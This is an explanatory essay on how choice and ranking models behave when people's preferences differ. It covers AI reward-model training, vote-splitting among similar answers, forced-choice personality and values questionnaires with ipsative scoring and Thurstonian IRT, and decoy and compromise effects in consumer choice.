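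Still, the correlations look sensible. Liking the first *Kill Bill* went with liking the second (0.57), and liking *Memento* went with disliking *Pearl Harbor* (−0.41). The correlations also matter for decisions where average popularity is a poor guide. The best two-item sushi menu under the logit model was fatty tuna and tuna, which largely please the same people. The probit model trained on three-way choices paired tuna with sea urchin, which is divisive but appeals to people who care less for tuna. More people in the test group found their favorite on the probit model's menu.

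### Telling groups apart

Utilities for different options are often correlated because the population contains groups with different tastes. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) ask whether developers can recover such groups when each person makes only one choice. In their model, a person's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, where β is the person's weights.

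Their proof shows that choices between two options can fail to reveal people's tastes. Suppose half the people have weights β and the other half −β. If someone in one half picks A over B with probability q, someone in the other half does so with probability 1 − q, so the average is 50% for every pair. The average would be the same if the two halves' opposing tastes were much stronger, or if nobody had any preference.

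Adding a third option distinguishes these cases. Suppose dog has the value +1 on a single feature, cat and feline have −1, and half the people give that feature a weight of b while the rest give it −b. If b is 0, everyone is indifferent and dog gets a third of the three-way picks. Dog's share rises to 43% when b is 1 and approaches half as the two groups' preferences get stronger.

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues. If an unlimited number of people each choose once from three options, their choices identify the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that the features vary enough from menu to menu, that the menus people see are unrelated to their tastes, and that extreme weights are rare enough. It also requires utility to be linear in features that the researcher already knows. Pairs could work too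 if each person answered many different ones, but the number of pairs needed per person grows with the number of features, which makes this impractical for a neural network.

The team tested the idea on a simulated personality test. They created three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and had each simulated person choose once between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Their algorithm alternates between assigning people to groups and training a language model for each group. When people chose from three phrases instead of two, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposite types and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, but fell from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third type. Models that had the true group labels and plenty of data scored between 71% and 77%, so three-way choices closed only part of the gap in accuracy.

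Even perfect three-way data would not settle one question raised by Saravanan and colleagues, which is whether individuals waver or fall into camps with fixed preferences. If each person wanted a dog on half of all days and a cat on the others, single picks from the full menu would still split 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, just as they would if half the people always wanted a dog and the rest always wanted a cat. Telling these cases apart requires asking the same people repeatedly. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each person's weights stay fixed.

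### How long rankings must be

The requirements are stricter when no known features link the options, so that each group has a separate worth for each option. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) prove in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* that rankings of fewer than 2k options can't always identify k groups. Two groups therefore need rankings of at least four options, and three groups need at least six. For two groups, four options are also enough.

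*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two equally large groups. One group ranks four answers A, B, C, D and the other ranks them B, A, D, C. In a different population, the two groups rank them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Any three of the four answers produce the same mix of rankings in both populations. In each population, half of the people put A over B and half put C over D. Rankings of all four answers show whether these are the same people, but rankings of any three do not.

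The rule describes the worst case, though. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, 2022) shows that even pairwise data identify two Bradley-Terry groups, except in a vanishingly small set of cases. One exception is two equally large groups with exactly opposite tastes. Identifying groups close to an exception would presumably take a lot of data. Zhao and colleagues have a similar result for more groups, which implies that rankings of eight options are almost always enough to identify up to six groups. Full rankings aren't always necessary. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia) proves that two groups can be identified from picks from menus of up to four options, or from rankings of only the top three.

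Li and colleagues tested the effect of ranking length by training a small language model on synthetic rankings. With pairs, the model assigned rankings to three or four groups no better than chance, but with longer rankings it recovered the groups. Some of that improvement would occur even if the groups were already known, because a longer ranking gives more clues about who made it.

People rarely rank eight answers, so Li and colleagues lengthen short rankings by having a language model write extra answers and placing them all below the ones that annotators ranked. They prove that the extra answers can make the groups identifiable, provided there are at least as many extra answers as groups and each group scores them differently. But the proof covers data in which any answer might be ranked first, whereas in practice the extra answers always go at the bottom. This placement assumes what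 people prefer without asking them. In a check with trained ranking models, 81% of the extra answers scored below the existing ones.

Their full method improved grouping accuracy by 43.7% on average over simpler methods, and ranking accuracy by 15.2%. Tripling the length of the rankings gave a smaller gain, 4.6% over training on the original short ones. In UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets, the "groups" were criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, which are probably easier to separate than groups of people.

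### When similar options split the vote

Developers who collect larger menus but keep the logit model can end up worse off than with pairs. Change the pet example so that 60% of people love cats and 40% love dogs. On the full menu, dog gets 40% of the picks, while cat and feline get 30% each. A logit model matches these shares exactly by giving dog the highest score:

r(dog) − r(cat) = ln(0.4/0.3) = ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29

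If people had chosen between only dog and cat, dog's score minus cat's would have been ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41, which correctly favors cat. A language model trained to maximize the three-way score would answer "dog", even though most people prefer cat.

Xu and colleagues generalize this to menus of k answers drawn at random from a language model. Each answer is one of two types, and each person wants one type and is indifferent among answers of that type. Let ζ be the share of the model's answers that are of the majority's type. As the data grow, training drives the language model entirely to the minority's type if the majority's share of the population is below

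F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^k) / (1 − ζ^k − (1 − ζ)^k)

Menus with only one type of answer don't show which type people want. On the mixed menus, F(ζ) is the average share of answers that are of the majority's type, so it is also how often that type would win if all answers were equally good. If that type wins less often than this, the logit model gives it a lower score.

Suppose 80% of the candidate answers are of the majority's type:

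| Answers per menu | Majority needed to avoid the reversal |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 10 | 78% |

In simulations where 60% of people preferred one type of answer and 80% of the candidate answers were of that type, training on pairs led the language model to give the majority's type consistently, but training on larger menus led it to give the minority's type. The incentive is perverse because the more often a model writes what most people want, the more those answers compete with one another. Direct preference optimization fails in the same way because it uses the same logit formula.

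The effect is strongest when people are completely indifferent among answers of the same type, as assumed here. Real answers of one type differ in quality, so the best would attract more than an equal share of the votes. But near-duplicates are common on real menus, given how similar Zhang, Milli and colleagues found chatbots' answers to be. On the grief menu, the one faith-based reply would gain an advantage if people who wanted a secular reply split their picks among the other three.

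Xu and colleagues also tested a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tended to answer it briefly, and GPT-4 more informatively. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to favor concise answers 30% of the time and informative ones 70%. There were two training sets of 800 menus each. Each menu in the first set had one answer from each model, and each menu in the second had one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4. The annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both sets.

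On new pairs, the reward model trained on two-answer menus predicted the choice about 70% of the time. The one trained on four-answer menus scored below 50%, worse than guessing, and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. This is expected from the arithmetic, because each four-answer menu had three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer. The GPT-4 answers together won 70% of the picks, or about 23% each, compared with 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer. The experiment shows that a neural network can make the same mistake as the formula. It used one prompt, simulated annotators and deliberately unbalanced menus, so it can't show how often this happens in practice.

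Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting each pick into pairs might be more robust, though they warn of possible flaws. The simplest way, which pairs the winner with each loser, doesn't help here. Suppose that out of 100 people, 40 pick dog, 30 pick cat and 30 pick feline. Those who pick feline also prefer cat to dog, but their picks add nothing to that comparison, so dog beats cat 40 to 30 and the fitted gap is again ln(4/3). Full rankings would solve the problem, because everyone who picks feline would also rank cat above dog, and cat would win 60 to 40. Asking people to choose between two options at a time would work too.

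Some training methods can still go wrong even with real pairs. Inclusive learning aims to make a language model give each type of answer as often as people prefer it. It scores each answer by the model's probability of writing it. If people split 60/40 between two types, each answer of the majority's type should be 1.5 times as probable as each answer of the minority's type. With 10 possible answers of each type, the majority's type makes up 60% of the output, as intended, but its share falls to 13% if the minority's type has 100 possible answers. Xu and colleagues expect the method to favor long answers, because there are more ways to word them.

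### Mistaking what was on the menu

All these calculations assume that the researcher knows which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when that assumption is wrong. In its example, a shopper notices only an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper, fuller bag will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

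In the simulations, a person shows a robot a path across a grid with patches of lava. The robot uses the logit formula to infer how much the person minds lava and long walks, then plans its own path. Regret is the loss from assuming the wrong menu of paths instead of the true one. The study sorts the errors by how the assumed menu differs from the true one, and by whether the best path on either menu was available to the person.

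| Best path available to the person? | Robot's assumed menu | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly different | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Partly different | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so most errors made no difference to the robot's path. The first two rows cancel out because, as the researchers prove, swapping the real menu and the assumed one turns any loss into an equal gain if the person would pick the same path from either menu. When both directions are equally likely, the error causes no loss on average.

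The large average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. In one case, the person had only two bad paths to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed the person had chosen from a different set of paths, in which that one was the longest and had the most lava, so it inferred that the person wanted a long path and lava. Similarly, suppose a dog lover is offered only "cat" and "feline" and picks "cat" because it is the plainer word. A researcher who believes the options were "dog" and "cat" will conclude that this person prefers cats.

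Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large menu when in doubt, since that makes such reversals less likely, though still possible. The robot in the peanut example assumed too large a menu and still got the shopper's preferences backwards, because she had noticed only one bag. The team mostly drew the menus at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In one other test, the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, a plausible human bias, and the regret was 0.67.

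AI developers can make this error even though they record exactly which answers they show. An annotator who reads only two of four long replies and picks the better one has chosen from a menu of two. The usual training loss still treats the pick as the best of all four, including the two that the annotator never read.

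## Questionnaires that make people choose between their values

Psychologists usually want to compare people, for instance to learn whether nurses value kindness more than accountants do. Forced choices make this difficult even when everyone answers without error and the researcher knows which options each person considered.

Suppose Maya values honesty, kindness and security at 9, 8 and 7 on some true scale of importance, while Tom values them at 4, 3 and 2. A questionnaire offers the values two at a time and asks which matters more. Maya and Tom both pick honesty over the other two, and kindness over security. With one point for each win, both score 2 for honesty, 1 for kindness and 0 for security. Their answers don't show that Maya cares more about all three.

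These scores are called ipsative because each person's scores add up to the same total, here 3. They correctly rank one person's values, but they can mislead when used to compare people. Priya values honesty, kindness and security at 1, 2 and 3, so she scores 2 for security. Maya scores 0 for security, although she values it more than twice as much as Priya does.

Longer questionnaires work the same way. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) describes a common format in which people see four statements and mark one as most like them and one as least like them. The statement marked "most" earns 2 points for the trait it measures, the one marked "least" earns 0, and the other two earn 1 each. Each set of four adds up to 4 points whatever the person picks, so everyone ends up with the same total.

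### Conflicts that come from the scoring

The fixed total has consequences that have nothing to do with what people value. Let S1 to Sm be the scores on m values, and let C be their total. A constant has no covariance with anything, so for each value i:

cov(Si, S1 + S2 + … + Sm) = cov(Si, C) = 0

The sum on the left includes the variance of Si itself, which is positive. The covariances of Si with the other scores must therefore add up to minus that variance. Adding these equations for all m values shows that the whole table of variances and covariances sums to zero. If every score has the same variance v, the variances contribute mv, so the m(m − 1) covariances must contribute −mv. The average correlation is then

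−1/(m − 1)

This is −0.5 for three values, −0.11 for ten and −0.03 for thirty.

The true correlations can be completely different from those in the scores. Suppose each of m values has variance v, and each pair has a true correlation of ρ, perhaps 0.6, because some people care more about everything. Choices remove each person's general level, much as if we subtracted the person's average from each value. After that subtraction, each value has a variance of (1 − ρ)v(m − 1)/m and each pair has a covariance of −(1 − ρ)v/m. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of −1/(m − 1) again, because ρ cancels. With three values, honesty and kindness would correlate at −0.5 whether their true correlation was 0, 0.6 or 0.9. This negative correlation arises because nobody can put both values first, so it isn't evidence that honest people tend to be unkind.

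The same thing happens with outside measures. For any measure y, such as how much people give to charity, the covariances of y with the m scores must sum to zero, because the scores add up to a constant. Suppose giving has true covariances of 0.5 with kindness, 0.3 with honesty and 0.1 with security. Subtracting the average, 0.3, leaves 0.2, 0 and −0.2. People who value security more now seem to give less, although they actually give slightly more. In an example that Brown and Maydeu-Olivares take from a 1970 article, scientists score low on aesthetic interests simply because they score so high on theoretical ones.

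These distortions also appear in real data. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares analyzed a questionnaire for sales and customer service staff that measures 16 traits with 32 menus of four statements. The 610 respondents rated every statement from 1 to 5 and also marked the most and least fitting statement in each menu. The average correlation between traits was 0.22 with ratings but −0.07 with counted choices, the value the formula predicts for 16 traits. When the researchers looked for broader dimensions behind the traits, they found dimensions such as "Agreeableness" in the ratings but opposites such as "Drive versus Agreeableness" in the counted choices.

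In a second group of 219 call center workers, flexibility and persuasiveness correlated negatively with performance bonuses (−0.21 and −0.14) when traits were scored by counting choices. When traits were scored from ratings, every significant correlation was positive. An employer who relied on the counts might have turned away flexible applicants because of an artifact of the scoring.

### Why psychologists use forced choice anyway

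Ratings don't reliably measure how much a person cares about the values overall either. If Maya rates the three values 9, 8 and 7 and Tom rates them 4, 3 and 2, she may care more about them, or she may just like high numbers. Some people agree with almost any statement. Forced choice removes a habit that adds the same amount to every rating, because the habit doesn't change which option a person prefers. For the same reason, it also removes any real difference in how much people care about the values overall.

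Forced choice also removes extreme responding, the habit of using only the ends of a scale, because stretching the ratings leaves their order unchanged. It reduces halo effects, in which a rater's overall impression of someone influences every judgment. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares cite a 2007 study of managers judging their staff, in which switching from ratings to forced choice raised the correlations between the managers' judgments and related personal attributes by as much as 50%.

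Many employers use forced choice mainly to prevent faking. A job applicant can claim to be honest, diligent and friendly on a rating scale, but has to give something up when choosing between equally attractive statements. The evidence that this works is mixed. Brown's *Personality Assessment, Forced-Choice* cites studies from 2000 and 2005 that found an advantage and others from 1960 and 2006 that did not.

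A 2019 meta-analysis by Cao and Drasgow was more favorable to forced choice. It found that faking can raise scores less with forced choice than with ratings, provided the comparisons are designed to resist faking, according to the summary in *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments* (Bürkner, 2022). Bürkner adds that measuring the rise in scores may miss some kinds of faking. If some applicants exaggerated their diligence and others their friendliness, average scores might barely change even though individual scores had become useless.

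Making the options equally attractive is hard because attractiveness depends on the situation. Bürkner, Schulte and Holling (2019), in *On the Statistical and Practical Limitations of Thurstonian IRT Models*, give the example "I am very talkative", which probably appeals more to applicants for sales jobs than to would-be auditors. A questionnaire that resists faking for one job may therefore not resist it for another.

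Researchers now also use the method on AI systems. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) gives language models 30 pairs of statements matched for desirability and asks them to grade each comparison from 1 to 7. It doesn't simply count which statements the models favor, because the counts would be ipsative.

### Rankings and best-worst surveys of values

The best-known forced-choice questionnaire about values is the survey that the psychologist Milton Rokeach published in 1973. People rank 18 goals, such as freedom and a world at peace, by their importance as guiding principles in their lives, and then rank 18 ways of behaving, such as being honest. Each ranking shows which item a person puts first in all 153 pairs in the list. The ranks in each list always add up to 171, so the scores are ipsative, meaning that they show only how important each item is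 to a person relative to the others in the list. Someone who holds all 18 goals sacred and someone who cares little about any of them can give the same ranking.

Another psychologist, Shalom Schwartz, developed a survey that instead asks people to rate dozens of values on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). In 2008, Julie Anne Lee, Geoffrey Soutar and Jordan Louviere offered a best-worst version. People pick the most and least important values from a menu of several, then do the same with further menus that mix the values differently.

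With well-chosen menus, seven questions can cover all 21 pairs of seven values. Each menu lists three values, and every pair appears together in exactly one menu. Picking the best and worst of three ranks all three, so each answer compares three pairs. A value's score is usually the number of times a person picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst. Each question adds one best and one worst, so each person's scores sum to zero.

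The fixed total of best-worst scores matters for Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbors are compatible and opposites conflict, as the pursuit of power does with concern for everyone's welfare. With a fixed total, the average correlation among ten equally variable values has to be −0.11, so a correlation of about that size is no evidence of a conflict. A correlation of −0.5 between two supposed opposites would be better evidence, because the fixed total doesn't determine which pairs are the most negative. Ratings can have the same problem, because Schwartz advises researchers to correct for differences in scale use by subtracting each person's average rating, which makes the ratings ipsative too.

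For some purposes, it is enough to know the order of a person's values. If we want to predict whether Maya would lie to spare a friend's feelings, knowing that she puts honesty above kindness helps more than knowing that she rates both highly. Brown considers ipsative scores useful in counseling and personal development, where nobody needs to compare one person with another.

### Modeling the comparison itself

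Brown and Maydeu-Olivares blame the scoring for these problems, not the choices. Counting treats each win as a fixed amount of a trait, although a statement may win only because the alternatives were worse. In 2011 they proposed a Thurstonian item response model, which treats each choice as a comparison between two utilities. (Item response theory, the "IRT" in several of these titles, is a family of models of how people's answers depend on their traits.) In this model, a person's utility for statement i is

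t(i) = μ(i) + λ(i) · η + ε(i)

Here η is the person's standing on the value that the statement measures, and μ is the statement's average appeal. The loading λ says how strongly the statement's appeal depends on the value, and ε covers everything else. If statement i measures value a and statement k measures value b, Thurstone's law then gives

P(i over k) = Φ[(μ(i) − μ(k) + λ(i)η(a) − λ(k)η(b)) / √(ψ(i)² + ψ(k)²)]

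where ψ is the size of the random part of each utility and Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a share of a bell curve.

Statements with different loadings can distinguish Maya from Tom. Suppose a statement about honesty and one about kindness both have a loading of 1. Maya's utilities differ by 9 − 8 = 1 and Tom's by 4 − 3 = 1, so they choose alike. If the kindness statement instead has a loading of 0.5, Maya's difference becomes 9 − 4 = 5 and Tom's becomes 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. If the kindness statement is also more appealing in general, which adds 3 to its utility for everyone, Maya will still usually pick honesty, while Tom will pick kindness more often than honesty.

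A second pair with the loadings reversed supplies what is missing. Maya's gap in favor of kindness is 8 − 4.5 = 3.5. Writing h and k for her standings on honesty and kindness, we have two equations:

h − 0.5k = 5

k − 0.5h = 3.5

The only solution is h = 9 and k = 8. Tom's gaps of 2.5 and 1 give 4 and 3 in the same way.

Researchers have to estimate these gaps from many choices between statements with different head starts, and they estimate the loadings from everyone's answers together. The model's zero is the average person, not complete indifference, so it can show that Maya values honesty more than most people do, but not that honesty matters to her in any absolute sense.

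Brown and Maydeu-Olivares tested the model on the customer service questionnaire. They averaged each person's 16 standardized scores to see whether anyone could come out high or low overall. When scores came from counting choices, these averages ranged only from −0.13 to 0.12. With the model, they ranged from −1.22 to 1.03, fairly close to the range for ratings. The model also removed the negative correlations with bonuses, leaving five significant correlations, all positive. The average correlation between traits rose from −0.07 to 0.12, about two-thirds of the way to the figure for ratings.

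This is good evidence that much of the distortion came from counting. It's less clear that the model recovered people's true levels. The ratings used for comparison may partly reflect a habit of agreeing with everything, which would inflate the correlations between traits. Respondents also rated the statements just before choosing among them, which may have made their answers in the two formats more alike. And on individual traits, the model's scores correlated only slightly better with the ratings than counts did, with a median of 0.70 compared with 0.68.

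### When choices can reveal a person's level

Brown (2016), in *Item Response Models for Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, works out when choices identify the zero point of each trait. The condition uses a matrix with one row for each pair of statements in a menu and one column for each trait. Each row has the loading of the first statement in the column for its trait, and minus the loading of the second statement in the column for the other trait. The zero points are identified if the rank of this matrix equals the number of traits, which means that any shift in a person's standings changes at least one comparison.

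The condition fails if all the loadings within each menu are equal, because adding the same amount to every trait then changes no comparison. It also fails if each trait has the same loading in every menu. For example, if honesty statements always have a loading of 1 and kindness statements always have 0.5, a person could gain one point of honesty and two of kindness without changing any comparison. Otherwise the condition usually holds. In one of Brown's examples, three menus with loadings of (1, 1, 1), (1, 1.2, 0.5) and (1, 0.7, 2.5) are enough for three traits.

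The second case applies to some surveys of values. A best-worst survey that words each value the same way in every menu gives that value the same loading each time. Rokeach's survey has only one menu per list, so each value has only one loading. Even a Thurstonian item response model therefore can't recover people's general levels from either survey. For the model to recover them, each value would need several statements with different loadings.

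Meeting Brown's condition guarantees an answer only with unlimited data. When the loadings within a menu are almost equal, the data barely determine the zero points. *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale*, a simulation study of combining choices with ratings, notes that researchers may then have to set some loadings equal and assume a value for a correlation. They rarely know the true figures, and wrong assumptions make the estimates less accurate.

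### The clash with equally attractive options

Loadings differ most when one statement expresses a value and the other expresses the absence of one. Suppose Maya compares "I keep my promises", which has a loading of 1, with "I ignore people who need help", which has a loading of −1. The gap is then the sum of a person's standings on honesty and kindness, which is 17 for Maya and 7 for Tom. But almost any job applicant would pick the first statement, so the choice would reveal little about them. Questionnaires that resist faking need equally attractive statements, so usually all of their statements express values rather than the absence of them.

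Bürkner and colleagues used simulations to measure how much this restriction reduces accuracy. Simulated people ranked three statements at a time, and the researchers compared the model's estimates with the true scores. In the table, reliability is the squared correlation between estimated and true scores, so 1 is perfect. The fourth column shows the average difference between the estimated and true correlations between traits.

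| Traits | True correlation between traits | Reliability, all statements desirable | Error in correlations, all statements desirable | Reliability, mixed statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.38 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.82 | −0.19 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.73 | −0.28 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.91 |
| 30 | As in a real questionnaire | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

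The tests with three or five traits used 27 menus per trait, and those with 30 traits used nine per trait. With three traits and only desirable statements, the model estimated a true correlation of 0.3 as about −0.2. Honesty and kindness would again appear opposed, which the model is meant to prevent. The high reliabilities for mixed statements depend on people answering honestly, which is doubtful when one option is obviously better.

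Two formulas from Bürkner show why the model struggles. For a pair of statements that measure different traits and have standardized loadings λ1 and λ2, the information about the person's average level on the two traits is

(λ1 − λ2)² / (2 − λ1² − λ2²)

and the information about the difference between the traits is

(λ1 + λ2)² / (4(2 − λ1² − λ2²))

Loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 give information of 0.04 about the level and 0.49 about the difference. If the second loading is −0.6, the information about the level rises to 1.96, 49 times as much. These formulas already assume the best case, in which people report exactly how much more one statement fits them than the other. Measuring preference strength wouldn't solve the problem, because it still describes differences between options.

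Bürkner suggests two ways around the problem. Designers could look for statements that point in opposite directions but sound equally attractive. This is hard, though some early evidence suggests it can work. Or they could use only desirable statements and make their loadings as different as possible. In Bürkner's calculations with 90 pairs and an average loading of 0.8, a difference of 0.3 within each pair gave reliabilities above 0.8 for 2 to 30 traits. A difference of 0.1 was usually not enough with five traits or fewer. The calculations assume that researchers know every loading exactly.

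The encouraging results for 30 traits also depended on favorable conditions. In *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) describe the earlier simulations' loadings of 0.65 to 0.95 as unusually high. When they used more realistic loadings and smaller samples, reliability was too low in most cases. When all the statements were desirable, the scores remained partly ipsative even with 30 traits.

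Studies of real people haven't settled whether the model predicts behavior better than counting does. Schulte and colleagues describe one study in which the model's scores correlated more consistently with outside measures, and two in which both methods gave similar results. In another study, the model's scores had an average correlation of 0.00 with job performance, compared with 0.38 for simple counts from the same questionnaire.

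Jansen and Schulze (2023) conclude in *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models* that modeling choices from menus of several statements gives biased results, and that mixing desirable and undesirable statements defeats the purpose of preventing faking. Furr and Fu (2025) introduce an alternative model for menus of any size in *Multidimensional Generalized Partial Preference Model for Forced-Choice Items*. Its estimates were satisfactory in simulations with menus of three and four statements.

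A new model may use the data better, but it can't supply information that the choices lack. In Brown's example, people choose between two differently worded statements about keeping their paperwork tidy. Tidy people agree with both statements and untidy people with neither, so both groups pick more or less at random. Brown argues that comparative judgments in general have this limitation, whichever model researchers use.

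### Reward scores have no common zero

The same algebra applies to reward models, with prompts in place of people and answers in place of values. If r is an answer's score, the training loss depends only on exp(r) for the chosen answer divided by the sum of exp(r) over the menu. Adding a constant b to every answer's score multiplies the top and bottom by exp(b), which cancels, so the loss stays the same whichever answer the annotator picked. The constant b can be different for every prompt.

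Suppose a reward model gives four replies to "I'm struggling with a loss" scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and gives four translations of a sentence scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If annotators always pick the highest-scoring answer, the loss is 0.44 for both prompts. Swapping the two sets of scores would leave both losses unchanged. The scores therefore don't show that the replies are better than the translations, even though the worst reply scores higher than the best translation. Maya's and Tom's values likewise differ by 5 points throughout but lead to identical choices.

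In Brown's terms, a prompt's constant has the same loading on every answer, which is the first of the two cases where the zero point is not identified. More annotators or longer rankings wouldn't help, because they would only add comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A trained network still gives each prompt's answers some overall level, but the annotators' picks don't determine it, so it must come from the network's design, starting weights and training procedure.

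The missing zero is harmless when a developer only wants the best answer to each prompt, or is choosing between whole language models, as in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem. But it matters when developers compare scores across prompts. For example, discarding every answer that scored below 5 would remove all four translations and none of the four replies. Average scores for medical and legal questions also couldn't show which kind a chatbot answers better.

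Letting annotators answer "none of these is good enough" could give the prompts a common reference point, but only if "good enough" meant the same thing for a reply to a grieving person as for a translation.

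## Experiments that change which options are offered

Adding an option, such as the answer "none of these is good enough", can change how people choose between the options already offered. Experimenters have most often studied this by offering some people two products and others the same two plus a third.

### What a third option can do

Suppose a shop sells two beers. One costs $1.80 for a six-pack and has a quality score of 50 out of 100, and the other costs $2.60 and scores 70. The shop then adds a third beer. Its effect on customers' choices depends on how its price and quality compare with those of the first two.

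| Third beer | Position | Typical result | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.70, quality 72 | Very close to the good beer | The good beer loses more buyers than the cheap one | Similarity effect |
| $1.80, quality 40 | Same price as the cheap beer, but worse | The cheap beer gains buyers | Attraction effect |
| $1.00, quality 30 | Cheaper and worse than both | The cheap beer, now in the middle, gains on the good one | Compromise effect |

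The psychologist Amos Tversky demonstrated the similarity effect in 1972, using choices between gambles and between college applicants. He proposed that people eliminate options step by step. A shopper picks an attribute, drops every beer that falls short on it, and repeats with other attributes until one beer is left. If the shopper starts with price half the time, the cheap beer gets half the picks. The rest of the time the shopper starts with quality, and the two good beers split those picks. This gives the same 50, 25 and 25 percent split as dog, cat and feline in the pet example, but here a single shopper can produce it.

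The similarity effect breaks IIA, but it respects a weaker rule called regularity. Under this rule, adding options can't raise the chance that someone picks one of the old ones:

P(A from M) ≥ P(A from M′), whenever M′ contains all of M and more

Every random utility model, including those that allow correlated tastes, implies regularity. Anyone who likes A best on a menu still likes it best when other options are removed, so adding options can't increase the share of people who choose A. As late as 1977, Luce considered regularity the only general property of choice probabilities that no data had contradicted.

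Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, contradicted it by adding an option that almost nobody wants, such as the $1.80 beer with a quality of 40. The cheap beer dominates this option, meaning that it is at least as good on both attributes and better on one. The good beer doesn't dominate it, because the good beer costs more. Researchers call the unwanted option the decoy, the option that dominates it the target, and the remaining option the competitor.

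The experiment had 153 business students choose among options in six categories: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film. Adding a decoy raised one car's share from 44% to 66%. The share of the target, the option the decoy was meant to favor, rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, by about 9 percentage points on average, while students chose the decoy itself only about 2% of the time.

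Why this happens is less clear. The decoy stretches the range of quality from 20 points to 30, which might make the good beer's 20-point lead look smaller. But an even worse decoy, with a quality of 30, stretches the range further, and Huber and colleagues found that such decoys worked no better. Or people may compare the beers in pairs and count how many comparisons each one wins. The cheap beer easily beats the decoy, while the good beer beats it less easily or not at all.

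In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) proposed that an undecided shopper looks for a choice that is easy to defend. An option that beats another on every count is easy to defend whatever anyone thinks about price and quality. In a study of 372 students, a $1.90 beer had a 31% share against a $2.80 rival. Its share rose to 43% with a decoy that favored it and fell to 19% with a decoy that favored the rival. Simonson told some students that classmates would evaluate their choices and might ask for a justification, and promised others confidentiality. The gap between the two kinds of decoy was about 17 points wider in the first group.

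Annotators are sometimes in a similar position. Zhang and colleagues report that people audited the written explanations annotators gave for their picks in Community Alignment. This is a sensible check on careless work, but Simonson's result suggests it could also push annotators towards answers that are easy to defend.

Simonson also predicted and found the compromise effect. Students chose between an apartment 11 miles away in good condition (rated 90) and one 6 miles away in worse condition (rated 75). Half chose the nearer one. Other students also read about a third apartment, 1 mile away and rated 60, that was described as unavailable. Of these students, 66% chose the apartment 6 miles away, although they could rent only the same two apartments. Across five kinds of product, an option's share of choices was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle. Having to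 justify the choice made little difference here (2.6 points), so the evidence that people look for a defensible choice is weaker for compromises than for decoys.

The compromise and similarity effects can work in opposite directions. A new option close to an old one draws away some of its buyers, but it may also attract buyers to the old one by making it the middle option. Simonson placed the added televisions and apartments some distance from the existing ones to limit the similarity effect. Outside experiments, nobody controls these distances, so either effect could be larger.

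### How far the attraction effect reaches

Nearly all the early experiments described each product with two numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argued in *The Limits of Attraction* that the attraction effect largely depends on this format. They offered people the same kinds of choice with an attribute shown as a number, a picture or a description, and recorded what share of them chose the target with and without a decoy.

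| Choice | How people learned about the attribute | Without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Chance of winning as a percentage | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles | Chance of winning as a shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Televisions | Picture quality as a score | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Picture quality as a photo | 53% | 35% |
| Orange juice | Taste as a score with a description | 14% | 26% |
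| Orange juice | Taste as a description only | 26% | 22% |
| Restaurants | Food and atmosphere as descriptions | 47% | 49% |

The drop for televisions shown as photos might have been chance, and it did not recur in a follow-up with about 4,000 web users. But the overall pattern is hard to dismiss. Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of five tests that used only numbers, and in two of five that added a picture or description to the numbers. They found none in 27 tests where people could see, taste or touch at least one attribute, or read about it without a number. In one of these, adding watered-down grape Kool-Aid seemed to put people off the normal grape drink, whose share fell from 53% to 39%. The researchers call a drop like this a repulsion effect.

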